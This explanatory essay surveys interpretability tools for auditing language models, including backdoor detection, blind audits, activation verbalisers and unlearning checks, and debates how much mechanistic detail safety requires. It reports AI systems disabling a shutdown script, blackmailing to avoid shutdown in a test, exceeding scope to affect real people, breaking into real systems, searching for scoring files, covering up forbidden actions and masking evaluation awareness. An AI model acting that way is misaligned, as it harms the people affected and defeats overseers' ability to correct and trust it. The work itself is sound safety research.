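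Other attempts at control have succeeded. The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original and monitors activity along the directions that changed most, without requiring anyone to know the trigger or label the directions. In 13 models with hidden triggers, it flagged 44–100% of the triggered responses the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless ones. Steering against the directions reduced the hidden behaviour to zero in nine of the models. The method needs the original model's weights and was tested on different models from those in *Ghost Hunt*, so the two results don't conflict.

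Researchers can also use labels to predict correctly what a removal will do. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it wasn't interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the model's J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. This effect was easier to predict than usual because the researchers had chosen the training that put those words there.

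### Finding problems that nobody has named

Researchers can use a list of named concepts to find events they did not anticipate. During the later training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

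In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The result was acceptable for the task, so an ordinary check of the answer might have missed the problem. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model here could teach it to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. In another transcript, the model searched for files that described how its work would be scored, and a "strategic manipulation" feature became active.

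The J-lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, so it can work without a list of concepts. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues saw words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in the readouts, though these words did not always appear in the model's output. They also examined two models that had been deliberately trained to have faults. The readouts included "reward" and "bias" for a model that exploits biases in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one inclined to write malicious code. The researchers already knew what was wrong with these models, so a blind audit is a better test of whether such readouts help.

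Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025 with the model that adds chocolate to recipes. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three succeeded, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The training data was especially helpful because it included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models. The developers had trained the model to exploit 47 of them.

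In a later version, AI agents did the auditing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

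Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, the activation verbaliser, reads an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

error = ‖h − reconstruction from the description‖²

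If the reconstructor can recover h, the description must contain much of the information in h. But training doesn't reward the description for being true or even readable. Both models first learn from Claude's summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions in plain language. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and a statement that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. A person can check claims about the text by reading it. Claims about what the model was "thinking" are harder to check, and the verbaliser might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

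Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched language, and even before the one obvious clue in the prompt, a mention of vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples had a prompt that someone had translated into English and an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

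In another case, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the calculator's, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

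An activation oracle is a similar tool that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. The question makes guessing easier, because an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can give a plausible answer without relying on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Their very simple training method probably made these problems worse.

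They also repeated the audit of the chocolate model with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with the NLA could do this without access to the training data. The NLA also improved results for agents that could search all the training data, but the SAE did not reliably help in either condition. The SAE found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

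This is the best example of a coarse tool finding something the user hadn't named, but the conditions were favourable. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, they usually found the answer quickly and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also produce about 500 words or word pieces for every activation, so nobody can read a long transcript this way from start to finish.

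### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Developers also use verbalisers to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied an earlier version of the NLA's verbaliser at the start of the model's turns in automated audits, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned a test. The researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of it unspoken, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. They found evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, or roughly 0.3%. Real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false positives than coding. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of the two is a poor measure.

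Because nobody can check these figures against the model's true state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changes when it should. When they steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness, the measured level rose or fell as expected. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The measured level fell or stayed the same in all 11, although some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

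The measure did badly on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, detecting evaluation awareness less often than the model wrote about it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the measure often detected no awareness even at tokens next to the written remarks. They recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

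### Auditing with neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on a wider range of hidden behaviours than the chocolate model offers. Fine-tuning seems largely to reuse neurons whose roles the model learned earlier, so an auditor can compare a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original and look up what the changed ones do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a blind audit of 68 fine-tuned models. Ten were harmless controls and 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hints at but never says. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

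| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron result should be compared with the 61% in the second row, because that auditor could also look inside the model. Neuron readings helped most when the behaviour never appeared in the output. One model discussed Israeli food only when the date was 2027, and none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times. Unlike a developer auditing a new model, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the audits.

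### Checking whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from a trained model. Developers usually judge success by the model's score on a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had gone through unlearning and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

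凤凰网 reports that researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

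This comparison needs no interpretability, but the researchers also looked inside the models to see how the knowledge could survive. They found two main mechanisms. In some models, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the computation that follows. In others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers but is then outweighed near the final layer. The four methods that work this way strengthen neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

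Interventions supported this account. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour made some of the right answers rank first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers found one direction along which unlearning had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Here a coarse description did predict the effect of a removal. The researchers had derived the direction from the change they wanted to undo, whereas in *Ghost Hunt* the direction came from general questions about danger.

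Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 out of 18 ordinary facts from the model. After they removed the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges as the author. A researcher could use the labels on those neurons to identify which fact was at risk, but not to predict that the model would name another Latin American writer.

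Earlier evidence for hidden knowledge came from outside the model. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other facts that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The same test would help show whether the nine models that did not rank most of the right answers first have lost the knowledge, or whether their training hid it in a way that also changes the ranking.

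## Does safety require full mechanistic detail?

Developers have used coarse tools to find problems in models whose mechanisms remain mostly untraced. How much mechanistic detail they need depends on what they want to claim. Researchers can establish that a model did something deceptive by investigating a single case well, but the claim that it will never do anything deceptive covers every input it could receive, including inputs nobody has thought of. People who disagree about how much detail safety requires often have different claims in mind.

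### Explaining one act

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda imagines that a developer catches a model putting a serious security hole in important monitoring code. The model might be working against its developer, or it might be confused. Nanda thinks the developer won't get a proper response without a rigorous case for what happened and why.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder incident that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already investigated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems, and the researchers told it that asking for the next one would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and never needed to look at its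 activations. The reasoning suggested that the model couldn't tell which instruction took priority, and when the researchers added that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied.

This worked because the model wrote down the relevant reasoning. In more serious cases, investigators may also want to examine the model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nine runs are enough to establish that the model does this. Investigators can compare them with the other 34 and, if they have the weights, check what the model represented when it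 acted.

Counting the other incidents is a different job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

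Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But four in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude breaks into systems when it can, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic was also searching for a kind of failure it already knew about.

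### How much testing can rule out

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate near the bound. Over a billion similar uses, that rate would mean about 300,000 failures.

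| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because real tests are rarely independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and only the scenario determines whether the model fails, the testers have effectively run 100 tests. The bound is about 3 in 100, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If the person or model that grades the tests misses half of the failures, any bound doubles.

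The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Nanda and colleagues report that the rate rose to roughly 8% after researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. Running more of the same tests would have tightened the bound without correcting the estimate. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because this kind of steering can itself cause misbehaviour.

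### What evidence from internals could add

Looking inside a model can make a rare failure easier to study if some more common internal state comes before it. Suppose a model fails only when it represents the idea "nobody will check this", and a probe detects that idea in 20 of 10,000 ordinary tests. The 95% upper bound on how often the idea occurs is about 30 in 10,000. Researchers then steer the model towards the idea in another 10,000 runs, and it never fails, so the bound on failures when the idea is present is 3 in 10,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives

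0.003 × 0.0003 = 0.0000009

or about 900 failures in a billion uses, instead of 300,000. (Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so confidence in the product is at least 90%.)

That is a large gain from 20,000 runs, but it depends on assumptions that ordinary testing doesn't need. The probe must detect the idea whenever it occurs in ordinary use, and steering must produce the same state that arises naturally. Most importantly, every failure must pass through that idea. If the model can also fail by another route, the steered runs give no information about those failures, and the bound for them is still close to 300,000. Models do have such routes, as in the model trained to add chocolate to recipes, where some pathways bypassed the features for reward-model biases.

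To rule out other routes, researchers would need to know which routes exist. This is probably the best reason for wanting a full account of a model's mechanisms.

### The case for full detail

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has long worked towards such an account. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, proposed listing all of a model's features as a way to gain confidence that it would never deliberately deceive anyone. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in April 2025 that looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

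The argument for full mechanistic detail is strongest for rare behaviour. A model may misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, perhaps in one prompt in a million. A random sample of 10,000 test prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, but a billion uses would include it about 1,000 times. The mechanism that makes the model respond to the trigger is in the weights, so someone who understood the weights well enough could find that mechanism without knowing the trigger.

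If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, this goal looks more practical. Anyone with the weights has a complete list of the neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves out some of the activity. Cammarata expects AI agents to run many of the experiments, which would let researchers check far more explanations than they could by hand.

Even a complete list of neurons falls well short of guaranteeing that a model is safe. In Cammarata's preliminary audits, roughly 2–4% of neuron poles are not yet understood. At that rate, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles that are not understood. An average over neurons can hide this problem, because a developer trying to rule out a behaviour has to worry most about the parts nobody understands.

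Nanda and colleagues listed other obstacles in 2025. Some, such as the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, matter less if researchers return to studying neurons, but that doesn't remove others, such as the way models compensate for removed components and the many forward passes in an agent's task.

### The case for starting at the top

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In the AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks argues that AI models are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce patterns that no single part displays. Meteorologists forecast the weather from higher-level patterns instead of tracing every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks wants AI researchers to start at a higher level too, by studying representations instead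 of single neurons or circuits. Hendrycks also argues that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

Size is another problem. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Hendrycks doubts that anything so short could capture what the model does. If it could, developers could presumably replace the model with something much smaller. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018 about networks that recognise pedestrians, arguing that if simple rules could do the job, programmers would already have written them.

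Hendrycks also points to the field's record, judging in May 2025 that the returns from more than a decade of work had been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. In the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but with a different set of texts it responded to something else.

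On this view, developers can improve safety without explaining the mechanism. They set an objective such as honesty, then measure and adjust a model's representations until the model meets it. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering and so has a stake in it, but some later results support the argument. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 using only a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda says the earlier work on near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

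Hendrycks argues that any short explanation of a model has to leave out unusual cases, which is where many of the risks are. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the article, because a direction for honesty is also a very short description. In a model whose residual stream has 10,000 numbers at each position, the direction is 10,000 numbers, tens of millions of times smaller than the model. It comes from examples that someone chose, and it may not work on others. Deception probes that did well on one dataset did slightly worse than guessing on different ones.

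A supporter of the top-down approach could reply that engineers can control an edge case without explaining it, by testing for it and adjusting the model. This works for edge cases they have already found. For undiscovered ones, Hendrycks's argument applies to both coarse and fine tools. The argument is weaker against a detailed explanation of a single act, which doesn't have to summarise the whole model.

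The comparison with weather has a similar limit. Forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. A developer trying to prevent a rare and severe failure may see no examples of it before releasing the model, and would then have little to check a high-level pattern against.

### Partial understanding, tested on tasks

Nanda and colleagues take a middle position. They would keep ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", but they consider near-complete understanding far out of reach. They want researchers to choose a goal that would matter for safety, such as stopping future models from acting differently in tests, and then find a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. They recommend starting with the simplest methods and moving to complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

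They reached this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first they tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. They made progress, but didn't know how small the error had to be before the features became useful. They learned more by trying the features on practical tasks. Simple probes were better at detecting known concepts, but the features were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

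A proxy task can test understanding. In the blind audit by Marks and colleagues, teams had to discover a model's hidden goal, which would be hard to do without learning something about the model. A claim about a mechanism can also lead to a testable prediction. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

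Proxy tasks can mislead too, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. A lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception. Success on a task also shows that a method found a problem the researchers had planted or already suspected, which is different from the evidence a developer needs to claim that a model will never do something.

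Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to its approach. One argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Judging research by its expected payoff within ten years might therefore rule out the work that matters most. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps, which can greatly reduce risk without ever solving the problem completely. The two sides disagree partly about how safe is safe enough, and experiments on current models will not settle that question.

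### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known advocate of decomposing models completely. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned thoughts they don't express and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

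One reason is that newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore work less well on newer models. Another reason is that Anthropic now has real incidents to investigate, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also says alignment training often generalises poorly, so the team wants to predict how training will change a model as well as explain what it has already done.

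These reasons concern usefulness and urgency, and they don't show that full decomposition is impossible. Lindsey's team still studies how models work, at several levels of detail. Its methods differ a little from those of Nanda's team. Nanda and colleagues say Lindsey's team follows its curiosity first and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check. They think this works partly because the team has early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover.

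Monitoring and root-cause work mostly support claims about particular actions. A monitor can also reduce harm without proof that the model is safe, if it catches enough bad actions in time for someone to stop them. But training a model against an internal monitor can move information to places the monitor does not read, so good readings after such training are weaker evidence.

### A current test of assurance

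Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in most situations. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic considers such misalignment only "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be absent based on any one of these, but is more confident based on all four together.

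Combining evidence in this way works best when the checks fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss a problem 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, they could both miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be more harmful, and harder to find, than it expects.

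METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

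Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions.

Their reasoning shows that the present assurance depends little on understanding the models. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a developer doesn't need to know what it would do with more power. As models improve, that argument becomes less useful, and developers will need better evidence about what their models tend to do. The reviewers did not think Anthropic's current evidence was strong enough to provide that assurance on its own.

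### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Medicine offers some support for acting on partial understanding. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Lithium helps many people with bipolar disorder, although researchers still don't fully understand why. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses into the brain, can reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but researchers still debate how it works.

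Doctors can rely on such treatments because controlled trials have compared patients who received them with similar patients who did not. A plausible mechanism is no substitute for such trials. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a controlled trial more patients died on them than on a placebo. Suppressing the heartbeats was a poor proxy for survival, much as a lie detector's benchmark score could be a poor proxy for how well it catches lies.

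Interpretability researchers can run similar comparisons. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with directions unrelated to safety, those directions served roughly as a placebo.

Drug trials can miss rare failures, as tests of AI models can. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. They can do this because the drug stays the same and most side effects harm one patient at a time. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a method that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. All the copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a prompt that makes one copy fail can use it on the others.
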